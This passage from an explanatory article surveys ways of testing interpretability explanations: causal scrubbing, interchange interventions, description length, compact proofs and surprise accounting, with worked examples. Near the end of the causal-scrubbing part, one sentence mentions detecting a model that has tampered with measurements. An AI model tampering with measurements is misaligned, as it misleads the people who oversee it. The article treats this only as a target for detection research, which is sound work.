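The table shows the scores of successive versions. The network's own loss is 0.0003 nats, and shuffling the labels raises it to 4.30. The last column uses a different baseline, a constant guess that every string has a 26% chance of being balanced, which is the true frequency. This guess has a loss of 0.57.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered (shuffled labels) | Loss recovered (constant guess) |
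|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two heads do the count test, one does the running-total test | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| 2. As 1, but the count heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| 3. As 2, with the source of the count heads' information | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| 4. As 2, with the running-total test split by position | 0.97 | 77% | −69% |
| 5. As 4, with a more accurate version of the proportion | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
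| 6. Both 3 and 5 | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

Version 2 corrected a real mistake in version 1, but version 1's score of 88% gave no sign of it. The count test gives the same result on most strings with or without the extra check, so a network that uses one form of the test loses little performance when the algorithm matches inputs on the other. In a control experiment on version 3, the researchers replaced the first-layer head's contribution to the count heads with its output on a random string. The score fell only from 88% to 84%, so most of it doesn't depend on the claim about that head.

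Scores fell as the hypotheses became more specific, because more specific claims allow more replacements. Version 6 combines activations from up to 51 different strings in a single run, and its loss is roughly the sum of the losses of versions 3 and 5. The researchers concluded that their explanation was reasonably but not completely accurate.

Version 6 also does worse than the constant guess, a baseline the researchers had left out of their results. They later said they should have included it, but argued that the explanation was still meaningful. The scrubbed network remains very confident, and they expected that adjusting its probabilities would make it much better than the guess. Its accuracy supports their argument, since it classifies 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. Even so, the score of 72% does not show that the scrubbed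 network predicts worse than the constant guess.

Larger models seem to balance parentheses in a less orderly way. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found many components that each make their own prediction. Some are reliable on a wide range of inputs, while others promote wrong answers. Errors occur when the unreliable components dominate, so a faithful hypothesis for such a model would have to include them too.

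### Induction heads

The second study examined a behavior that researchers thought they understood well. After the text "Mr. Dursley ... Mrs. Durs", a language model should predict "ley", because "ley" followed "Durs" the first time. Earlier work attributed this skill to induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

An attention head computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position. Where they match well, the head copies information, called the value, from that position. In the standard account, the query comes from the current token and the value from the token to be copied. The key comes from a head in the previous layer that records which token came just before each position.

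*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each, using only positions where induction is likely to help. The model's loss there is 0.160, and it rises to 0.213 when the two induction heads get their activations from an unrelated text. The scores show how much of this difference each hypothesis recovers, first with the queries, keys or values scrubbed separately and then with all three scrubbed together.

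| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Several first-layer heads run unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, three of those heads reduce to reading the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

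The standard account did badly, although some of the researchers who had proposed it had guessed roughly this result beforehand. One main addition to the account was that induction heads use more than one earlier token to determine where they attend, so a match on "D" and "urs" together counts for more than a match on "urs" alone. The other involved first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. The positions of these copies vary from text to text, but the result is nearly the same as attending only to the current token, because all the copies are identical.

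In their own study, the Redwood researchers didn't choose between hypotheses by score alone. They preferred the last hypothesis, which had more content but a lower score, to the one that scored 91%. The 91% came from letting several heads run normally without claiming anything about what they do.

These percentages are lower than those for the parentheses mainly because the baseline is so close to the model's loss. Against a baseline of 4.30, as in the other study, even the standard account would have scored 99%. The hypotheses were also simpler. They specify which paths carry information but not which features that information represents, so the experiments amount to careful resampling ablations.

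Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, found the same role for context in five induction heads of a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When a token had been followed by different tokens at different points, the heads generally used the text before the token to attend to the right successor and ignore the others.

### How false hypotheses pass

A true hypothesis should survive the replacements, but a false one can too. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for such cases in small programs whose workings they knew. They began with an example where the method works well, a program that adds four digits from left to right. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of zero, as did the order that swaps only the first two digits, which doesn't change any intermediate sum. The more of the computation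 the other orders got wrong, the higher their scrubbed loss.

The method failed when errors canceled out. In one example, a program should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. It adds them all correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number with 1 or −1 at random. A quarter of the time, 1 becomes −1 and the error shrinks to 0. Another quarter of the time, −1 becomes 1 and the error grows to 4. In the remaining half, the number and the error stay the same. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

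This depends on the choice of loss. With squared errors, the average would rise from 4 to 6 and the hypothesis would no longer score 100%. Checking each example separately would also reveal the problem, and the Redwood researchers told Scheurer and colleagues that they had started doing this. Cancellation can happen only if the program makes mistakes, because replacements can't improve perfect answers. It is therefore a bigger risk for language models, which are often wrong about the next word, than for the parenthesis network.

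A hypothesis can also leak the right answer into the test. The Redwood researchers describe a network that is asked for a bit it can't compute. It guesses on easy questions and answers "I don't know" on hard ones, where a wrong guess is penalized more. The false hypothesis is that it outputs its guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. For a hard question whose answer is 1, the algorithm selects inputs on which the hypothesis gives 1. Half of these are easy questions on which the network guessed 1, so half of the "I don't know" answers turn into correct ones. The scrubbed network then does much better than the original.

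Something similar happened in the parenthesis study when the researchers made version 4 more specific. They split the information at each position into separate terms, each taken from a different string. The score rose from 77% to 84%, although extra claims normally lower it. Combining unrelated strings had diluted misleading signals that a single string would have passed on intact. The researchers did not consider the improvement legitimate.

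Other hypotheses pass because they are not specific enough. Scheurer and colleagues built a program that checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for two positive numbers, and proposed the hypothesis that it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$. The two conditions are equivalent, so a hypothesis with a single node passes perfectly, even though it leaves out the two fractions the program computes. Similarly, "this part sorts the list" passes for any sorting method. More specific hypotheses fix this, because one that spells out the steps of a particular method would fail on a network that uses another.

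In the extreme case, the proposed feature has a different value for every input in the dataset, so the only input that matches the reference is the reference itself. Scrubbing then leaves every activation unchanged, and the hypothesis scores 100% without being tested.

Lookup tables also pass the test, because researchers can rewrite the network in any form that gives the same outputs, including a list of every input with its output. For the dice network, the list has 36 entries. A table of sums would pass the test for the adding network even if the network had learned to carry. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up by the Redwood team, calls this freedom to rewrite one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. The researchers didn't want to give it up because they needed it to state ordinary hypotheses, such as that only one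 direction in a layer's activations matters.

They reply to the lookup table objection by saying that causal scrubbing checks whether an explanation is faithful to the network, and isn't meant to ensure that the explanation is mechanistic or gives any insight. Shlegeris later went further and regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses. He thought it better to say that the method derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with what the network does. That prediction can sometimes be true even if the hypothesis is false.

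A stricter version would let an opponent choose among the permitted replacements. In the addition example, the opponent could always set the last number to 1, which raises the average error from 2 to 3 and lowers the score to 75%. For the split version of the parenthesis hypothesis, the opponent could take all the terms from the same string, which brings the score back down to 77%. But the opponent may also rewrite the network in a form that doesn't fit the original hypothesis, and neither Redwood nor ARC had found a general way to combine the two. The Redwood researchers suspected that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation.

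### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing only makes replacements that should leave the output unchanged, whereas interchange interventions make replacements that should change it in a predictable way. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat both as ways to check whether a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes a network.

Their example is a network that receives two pairs of shapes and should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. If the base input is two pentagons, then a triangle and a square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". Researchers then run the network on a source input whose first pair is a square and a pentagon. They record the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold the first pair's result and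 copy them into the run on the base input. The same change in the algorithm switches the first result to "no match". Both results are now "no match", so the algorithm outputs "true", and the network should too.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such experiments in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm, and its output matched the algorithm's in every experiment, including over half a million that replaced both results at once. In a trained network, the relevant information is usually spread over many neurons, so distributed alignment search looks for directions in a layer's activations that behave like the algorithm's intermediate results.

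Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can disagree about the same hypothesis. Suppose two neurons each track whether a photo shows a cat, but the network uses only the first. The hypothesis is that the network outputs "cat" only when both neurons indicate a cat. Causal scrubbing gives each neuron its activation from a photo of the same animal, so the output doesn't change and the hypothesis scores 100%. An interchange intervention on a cat photo copies in the second neuron's activation from a dog photo. The hypothesized algorithm then outputs "dog" while the network still outputs "cat", so the hypothesis fails.

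This case matters for the explanation-based criterion of knowledge because the second neuron is correlated with a fact but contributes nothing to the output. When a reader suggested adding tests in which the behavior should change, a reply under *Causal Scrubbing* warned that such tests may put the network in situations that never normally arise. A correct hypothesis about the network's ordinary behavior could then fail the tests.

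Interchange interventions also compare the network's output with the algorithm's in each experiment, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. But they don't solve the problem of coarse hypotheses. An algorithm with a single step has no intermediate results to exchange, so researchers can check only its outputs.

The two methods' scores aren't comparable either. In the dice example, the false claim that node A detects even numbers recovered 31% of the loss. If researchers instead exchange A's activation between random pairs of rolls, the network and the false algorithm agree 83% of the time. The claim is wrong about A for two of the six results of the first die, and even then the error affects the output only when the second die is low. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't subtract a baseline, so even a poor hypothesis can get a high score if most outputs are the same anyway.

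Geiger and colleagues define a more general measure that includes this accuracy as a special case. An exact abstraction has to match the network under every intervention, which real explanations rarely do. An approximate abstraction has a degree of error that depends on how we measure the difference between network and algorithm, which interventions we try and how often, and how we summarize the results. In one of their examples, an algorithm that works only with multiples of 10 approximates ordinary addition. It rounds 17 + 25 down to 10 + 20 and gets 30, while the true sum of 42 rounds down to 40. The algorithm is too low by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the average error is 4.5.

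Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and how faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input and a looser one for others. They also show that the performance a network keeps under causal scrubbing is another instance of their measure.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Interchange interventions have been used more widely than causal scrubbing. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 survey of methods lists 15 papers that use interchange interventions and nine that use distributed alignment search, but only the original work for causal scrubbing. Some of these researchers invented interchange interventions, so they may know that literature better. But Shlegeris also wrote in a later review that there had been little follow-up to causal scrubbing. Another commenter thought this too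 pessimistic and pointed to several uses.

Much of the recent work on circuits, including the MIB benchmark, *Circuit Condensation* and *CircuitKIT*, replaces activations only outside the circuit and drops the rest of the algorithm, so it doesn't test claims about what the circuit's own parts compute.

Shlegeris gave a more basic reason for the lack of follow-up. A few months after publication, he wrote that he most regretted thinking he knew what the percentages meant. If an explanation scored 95%, he would have been inclined to accept it as basically correct, but he couldn't tell whether a score of 50% meant the explanation was mostly right with some details missing or too incomplete to be useful. He came to believe nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy. The low scores helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. He advised researchers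 who study model internals to judge their methods by practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements.

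## Description length and compact proofs

Loss recovered and causal scrubbing both give a perfect score to an explanation that keeps the whole computation, and causal scrubbing also accepts a lookup table. Penalizing explanations for their length removes the advantage these explanations have. Researchers measure length either as the number of bits needed to write an explanation down or as the amount of computation needed to prove something with it.

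### The two-part code

The minimum description length principle comes from statistics. To compare explanations of some data, imagine sending the data to someone as a message in two parts. The first part is the explanation $E$. The second part contains whatever corrections the receiver still needs to reconstruct the data $D$ exactly. The best explanation is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

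$$L(D) = L(E) + L(D \mid E)$$

Both lengths are in bits, in a code the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies this to neural networks by treating the network's behavior as the data. The first length then measures how complex the explanation is, and the second measures how much of the behavior the explanation gets wrong.

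Suppose the network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 is right on all 10,000 pairs except the 100 in which both numbers end in 9. On those pairs it does not carry, so its answer is 10 too low. Each answer is one of 199 possible values and takes 7.6 bits to write down. Correcting a wrong prediction takes about 21 bits, 13.3 to name the pair and 7.6 for the answer. The table uses assumed lengths of 500 bits for a description of addition with carrying and another 60 for the exception.

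| Explanation | Explanation (bits) | Corrections (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76,366 | 76,366 |
| List of all 10,000 outputs | 76,366 | 0 | 76,366 |
| Adds and carries | 500 | 2,093 | 2,593 |
| Adds and carries, except when both numbers end in 9 | 560 | 0 | 560 |

The list of outputs is now no better than having no explanation. The exception is worth including because it takes 60 bits to state and saves 2,093. But if researchers removed all but two of the pairs ending in 9 from the set of inputs, listing the two errors would take only 42 bits. The shortest message would then leave out the exception, even though the network hasn't changed.

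A short description of the outputs can also be wrong about the mechanism. If the network had memorized all its answers, including the wrong ones, the 560-bit explanation would still describe its outputs perfectly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part of the network computes, within some tolerance. They look for the least complex explanation whose error stays below a limit that the user sets, rather than adding the two lengths together. Interpretability researchers can measure the error separately because they have the exact network, whereas statisticians usually have only noisy data.

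### Dependence on the code

The 500 bits for addition depend on the language in which the description is written. In a language with a built-in command for addition, the description might take only a few bits. Another language could use a single symbol for this network's entire list of outputs. Between two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions differ by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This limit doesn't help much when the translator is longer than the explanations. Gauderis and colleagues consider the length of an explanation in human terms subjective, because it depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and computing ability.

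Bits are also only one way to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures and warn that they may rank explanations differently: the number of entities an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A table of 10,000 correct sums might count as a single entity, and it takes 76,366 bits to write out. Its Kolmogorov complexity may be only a few hundred bits, because a short program can do the additions and print the table. For a network that adds correctly, this third measure would barely penalize the lookup table.

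### Sparse autoencoders as compression

One early application was to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending the activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once. For each token, the sender then lists the active entries and how strongly each is active, and the friend adds them up. With enough text, the cost of the dictionary becomes negligible. If $L_0$ of the $D$ entries are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

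$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues used this formula to compare three descriptions of activations in GPT-2. A published autoencoder with 25,000 entries, of which 65 were active per token, needed 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits for each strength. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly took 5,376 bits. The third description has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one entry is ever active. The paper gives its length as 13,993 bits, but this comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives 2,006 bits. The autoencoder's description is still the shortest, though it has the advantage of being inexact, since it captures 93% of the variance in the activations while the other two lose nothing.

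Researchers had usually preferred autoencoders with as few active entries as possible, and by that standard the third description is the best. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared this standard with description length by training autoencoders of various sizes on handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error. The largest dictionaries had the fewest active entries and contained near-copies of whole digits from the dataset. The smallest contained dots and fragments. The shortest description came from a medium-sized dictionary, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

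Description length also helps decide when to split an entry. Suppose features A and B are each present in half of all inputs, independently of each other. With one entry for each feature, each entry takes 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits per input. An autoencoder could instead have three entries, for "only A", "only B" and "both". This split is sparser, with an average of 0.75 active entries instead of 1, but each entry takes 0.81 bits, so the total rises to 2.43 bits. If A and B always occur together, only the "both" entry is ever active and the total falls to 1 bit, so the combined entry is worthwhile.

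The best code depends on how the features are related. If half of all inputs show an animal and half of the animals are birds, separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per input. A code that includes an entry for birds only when there is an animal takes 1.5. Researchers also have to choose how much error to tolerate and how precisely to record each strength. Since the message contains only activations, even the shortest message doesn't explain how the network computes them.

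### Splitting up the weights

A network's weights determine what it computes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the weights into components that add up to the original weights. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −4 could be split into one component with weights 2 and 0 and another with weights 0 and −4. When the neuron's second input is zero, only the first component can affect its output.

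A network's weights can be split into components in many ways. Braun and colleagues used the minimum description length principle to derive three requirements for a split. The components must be faithful, meaning that they add up to the network's weights. As few as possible should be needed on any one input. Each component should also be simple, as measured by its rank, the number of independent directions in its weight matrices. Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single component.

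Ideally, each component corresponds to one mechanism, even if the mechanism is spread over several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting the corresponding component should affect only inputs for which the network uses this fact. To find components, Braun and colleagues estimated how much each one affected the output on a given input. They kept the most influential ones and trained them to reproduce the output without the others. In three toy networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

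*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same three properties in a different way. A second network learns to predict which components matter on each input, and the components are trained so that removing random amounts of the others changes the output little. Bushnaq and colleagues then applied this approach to the small language model described earlier, adding removals chosen to damage the output as much as possible. Of the roughly 10,000 components in use, an average of 205 mattered for each token. Specifying which ones takes up to 2,700 bits per token, so even a sparse account of a single prediction is long.

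Lookup tables are a problem here too. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate component for every training input, each of which reproduces the network's output on that input by itself. One further component makes the sum equal the original weights. The decomposition is faithful and uses one component per input, but it reveals nothing about how the network works. To exclude it, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay roughly the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant components is removed. In the lookup table, any components left in place for other inputs would interfere with the right one.

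This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the network's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should give the right output on both. But too strict a requirement would exclude good decompositions, because a carefully chosen combination of removals can exploit random noise in circuits that are hardly in use. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest testing the combinations that researchers might realistically want to remove.

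Bushnaq and colleagues also question whether they are minimizing the right description length. Their method looks for a short description of the weights used on each input, but the goal is a short description of the computation those weights carry out. Rank is only a proxy for the complexity of that computation, and they know of no general way to measure it.

### Proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least some number. The proof consists of a program that computes this number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. A false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but not make it false. They measure the proof's length in computation,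 as roughly the number of arithmetic operations in one run of the program.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has a single attention head and no layers of neurons. The head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. Given 50, 49, 20 and 3, it puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49.

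The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and counts the correct answers. The trivial proof guarantees only 0% accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote another 101 proofs that use some understanding of the network.

The most accurate of these, the "cubic" proof, relies on the way attention averages information. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. Each simpler input contains at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). For the input 9, 4, 6, 2, the proof checks inputs such as 9, 4, 4, 2 and 9, 6, 6, 2. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

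The "sub-cubic" proofs save more work by treating small numbers less precisely. The head barely attends to numbers far below the largest one, so their exact values hardly matter. The proofs assume that each of these numbers has the worst effect any number in that range could have, which avoids checking each one separately. If the network might be wrong under that assumption, the proof counts the input as an error.

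| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ (2 million) |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder worst cases | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ (2 million) |
| Trivial | 0% | almost none |

The cubic proof loses less than 5 percentage points of accuracy and needs about four million times less computation than brute force. The sub-cubic proof cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but loses a further 25 points.

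The last two sub-cubic rows differ because their proofs combine worst cases differently. Suppose one quantity is 0 when a number is even and 10 when it is odd, and another is 10 when the number is even and 0 when it is odd, give or take 1. Their sum is always at least 9. A proof that minimizes each quantity separately gets 0 and −1, so it can guarantee only −1, even though the first minimum requires an even number and the second an odd one. Moving the predictable part of the second quantity into the first before minimizing gives 10 and −1, which recovers the 9. In the transformers, a similar rearrangement doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

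Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation with the worst possible replacements. Resampling ablation uses random values, while a proof has to allow for the values that would hurt performance most. This is close to the stricter version of causal scrubbing in which an opponent chooses the replacements.

Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues measured this understanding by counting how many numbers were still needed to describe the network fully, given what the proof assumes about its structure. The count was about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 8,000 for the sub-cubic one. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that better fitted the proof's simplifying assumptions. In the clearest case, the fit to one of these assumptions accounted for 41% of the variation in the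 guarantees. A loose guarantee can therefore indicate an inaccurate explanation, but other things affect it too.

The method gives a length and a guarantee for each proof but no way to weigh one against the other, so we can't use it to decide whether the cubic or the sub-cubic proof is the better explanation. Surprise accounting addresses this by measuring both the length and the guarantee in bits.

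### Modular addition, group operations and crosscoders

The transformers in this first study had no layers of neurons, which are harder to analyze. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and subtracts 59 if the result is 59 or more. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as waves, but they had to run the layer of neurons on every input to check what it did with the waves.

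Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the areas add up to roughly

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer, and $k$ is the frequency of the wave. The right side is largest when $c = a + b$, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

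Yip and colleagues used only the weights to prove limits on how far the layer's nonlinear part could be from the integral. The limits were 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the wave, while the true error was 3% to 5%. A limit of 100% or more would have been useless. The limits are loose partly because some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and nobody knew how to account efficiently for the way these errors partly cancel. The result covers one step of the computation and doesn't guarantee the network's accuracy.

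Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to settle the disagreement between the two incompatible explanations mentioned in the first section, which both concern this kind of task. Their networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the two combined. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

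To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues built an idealized network that follows it exactly and calculated how far the correct answer's score leads the next highest. They then proved a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must also give the correct answer.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. One of two older explanations guaranteed 0% accuracy for all of them. Wu and colleagues' own explanation, which combines elements of both older ones, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time that brute force takes (0.75 seconds instead of 2.20). For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and Wu and colleagues found that many of these didn't have the structure their explanation describes. Ablation-style experiments were less informative. When Wu and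 colleagues repeated the experiments behind the older explanation on a network for which it couldn't be true, the results still appeared to support it.

All these proofs required people to work out the mechanism and write a program by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. The proof bounds the error layer by layer, multiplying the largest possible error so far by the most the next layer could magnify it, then adding that layer's own error. If every layer could triple an error, an error of 0.001 could grow to 2.2 after seven layers.

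Part of each layer's own error comes from interactions between features. A neuron responds to the sum of its inputs, so its response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each one separately. For the small story-writing model in the study, the resulting bounds were informative within a single layer of neurons but useless for the whole model.

### The objection from incidental interactions

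ARC funded the work by Gross and colleagues, but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behavior. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof must use the worst-case value of that term.

Suppose 100 parts each add an error of 0.01, with a random sign. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it can rule out that all the errors have the same sign. With 10,000 parts, the typical total is 1 and the worst case is 100. The gap between the typical and worst-case error widens as the network grows, even if people understand each part equally well.

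Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a network with a single attention head. The matrix that determines attention is a product of several smaller matrices. Simplifying the product itself caused only a small error. Simplifying each of the smaller matrices would have made the proof shorter, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

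ARC relates this to a familiar difficulty in mathematics. Mathematicians are confident that about a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, because the digits look random and no known pattern favors one digit, but nobody has proved it. ARC proposes estimating error terms instead of bounding them.

The objection is also a problem for the explanation-based criterion of knowledge. To rule out the unlikely case where small errors add up to a large one, a proof may need facts about parts of the network that contribute nothing to its predictions. A criterion that required a tight proof would then count too much as knowledge, just as one that requires a full trace does.

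Researchers who work on proofs accept much of this. Wu and colleagues regard a tight guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't regard a useless guarantee as strong evidence against one, because someone might have turned a good explanation into a bad proof. They recommend using proofs alongside ablation experiments. On this view, proofs can be useful without covering an entire large model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider proofs promising, because they favor explanations with many of the qualities philosophers look for, though Jaburi coauthored the study of group operations.

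Another response is to reduce the number of interactions that a proof has to bound. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes crosscoders trained with a penalty on interactions, so that each neuron responds mainly to one feature at a time. The researchers then removed all but the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. The crosscoder trained with the penalty kept 63% of the loss recovered by its full set of features, compared with 10% for one trained without the penalty. Moderate penalties hardly affected how accurately the crosscoder reproduced activations, and the tradeoff was similar in models of very different sizes. The researchers still did not expect their procedure to give an informative guarantee for a whole model. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case.

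## Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation assumes no structure except what someone has pointed out. The argument that about a tenth of the digits of π are zeros is an example, and its estimate could change if someone discovered a pattern in the digits. Surprise accounting scores such explanations by adding up, in bits, the coincidences they rely on and those they leave unexplained.

### Estimates open to revision

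*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) illustrates this kind of reasoning by estimating how many completed Sudoku grids exist. There are $9^{81}$ ways to fill 81 squares with the digits 1 to 9. In a valid grid, each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. A random filling has about a 1 in 1,068 chance of meeting this requirement for any given row, column or box. Treating the 27 requirements as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids, which must be wrong because valid grids exist.

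Suppose someone then points out that we can fill the nine boxes correctly first. This gives each row and column a better chance of being correct, and the estimate rises to about 15,000. The true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$. The estimate is far too low because it still ignores that the rows and columns are correlated with one another. A heuristic explanation can therefore be badly wrong without any sign of error. Wu also warns that someone could push an estimate toward a wrong value by choosing which facts to point out.

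The Alignment Research Center hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst structure that could exist. Interpretability researchers often reason this way already. If strong weights connect a curve-detecting neuron in an early layer to one in a later layer, they conclude that the early neuron helps activate the later one. A proof would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal, but researchers assume that none does until someone finds one that does.

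### The formula

The surprise of an event with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, the same formula as for a network's loss on a single answer. ARC scores an explanation by its total surprise, and lower is better:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behavior given the explanation}$$

The surprise of the explanation counts how often part of it turned out to be true for no apparent reason. Checking a feature of the network that could equally well have been different adds one bit, but checking something that already follows from the rest of the explanation adds none. The other term measures how unlikely the behavior still is given the explanation.

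The two terms correspond to the length and guarantee of a compact proof, but both are in bits, so we can add them and use the total to compare a short, vague explanation with a long, precise one. Statisticians use a similar sum, the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model both for its free parameters and for fitting the data badly.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Jacob Hilton, who wrote ARC's post on surprise accounting, demonstrates the method on the small logic circuit from the first section. The circuit has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and all eight feed into each of two trees of seven gates. Each tree combines the signals in pairs until one is left, and a final gate combines the results of the two trees. Each of the 15 gates is either an AND gate, which outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, or an OR gate, which outputs TRUE if at least one is. Thirty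 wires lead into these gates, and some have a NOT gate, which turns TRUE into FALSE and vice versa.

The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all $2^8 = 256$ settings of its inputs. The table shows the total surprise as Hilton points out more of the structure. The behavior's remaining surprise is $256 \times \log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the explanation assigns to TRUE on each setting.

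| Structure pointed out | Surprise of the explanation | Probability of TRUE | Surprise of the behavior | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 × 1 = 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 0.75 | 256 × 0.415 = 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 1 + 15 = 16 | 0.78125 | 256 × 0.356 = 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 16 + 7 = 23 | 1 | 256 × 0 = 0 | 23 |

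Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs FALSE only if both inputs are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time when the inputs are random. This observation removes more than half of the total surprise.

We find the pattern of NOT gates by comparing each wire in the top half of the circuit with the wire in the same place in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven pairs, both wires have one or neither does. Each of these 15 facts could have been otherwise, so together they add 15 bits of surprise.

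Because of this pattern, the two halves start from opposite values, with a correlation of −1. If a gate in the top half is an AND and its counterpart is an OR, their outputs are again opposite. If both are of the same type, their outputs agree half of the time, as unrelated signals would. The explanation does not yet include any pattern in the AND and OR gates, so both cases count as equally likely, and the correlation halves to −0.5. It halves again in each of the next two layers, to −0.25 and then to −0.125 at the final gate. The probability that both of the final gate's inputs are FALSE falls only from 25% to 21.9%.

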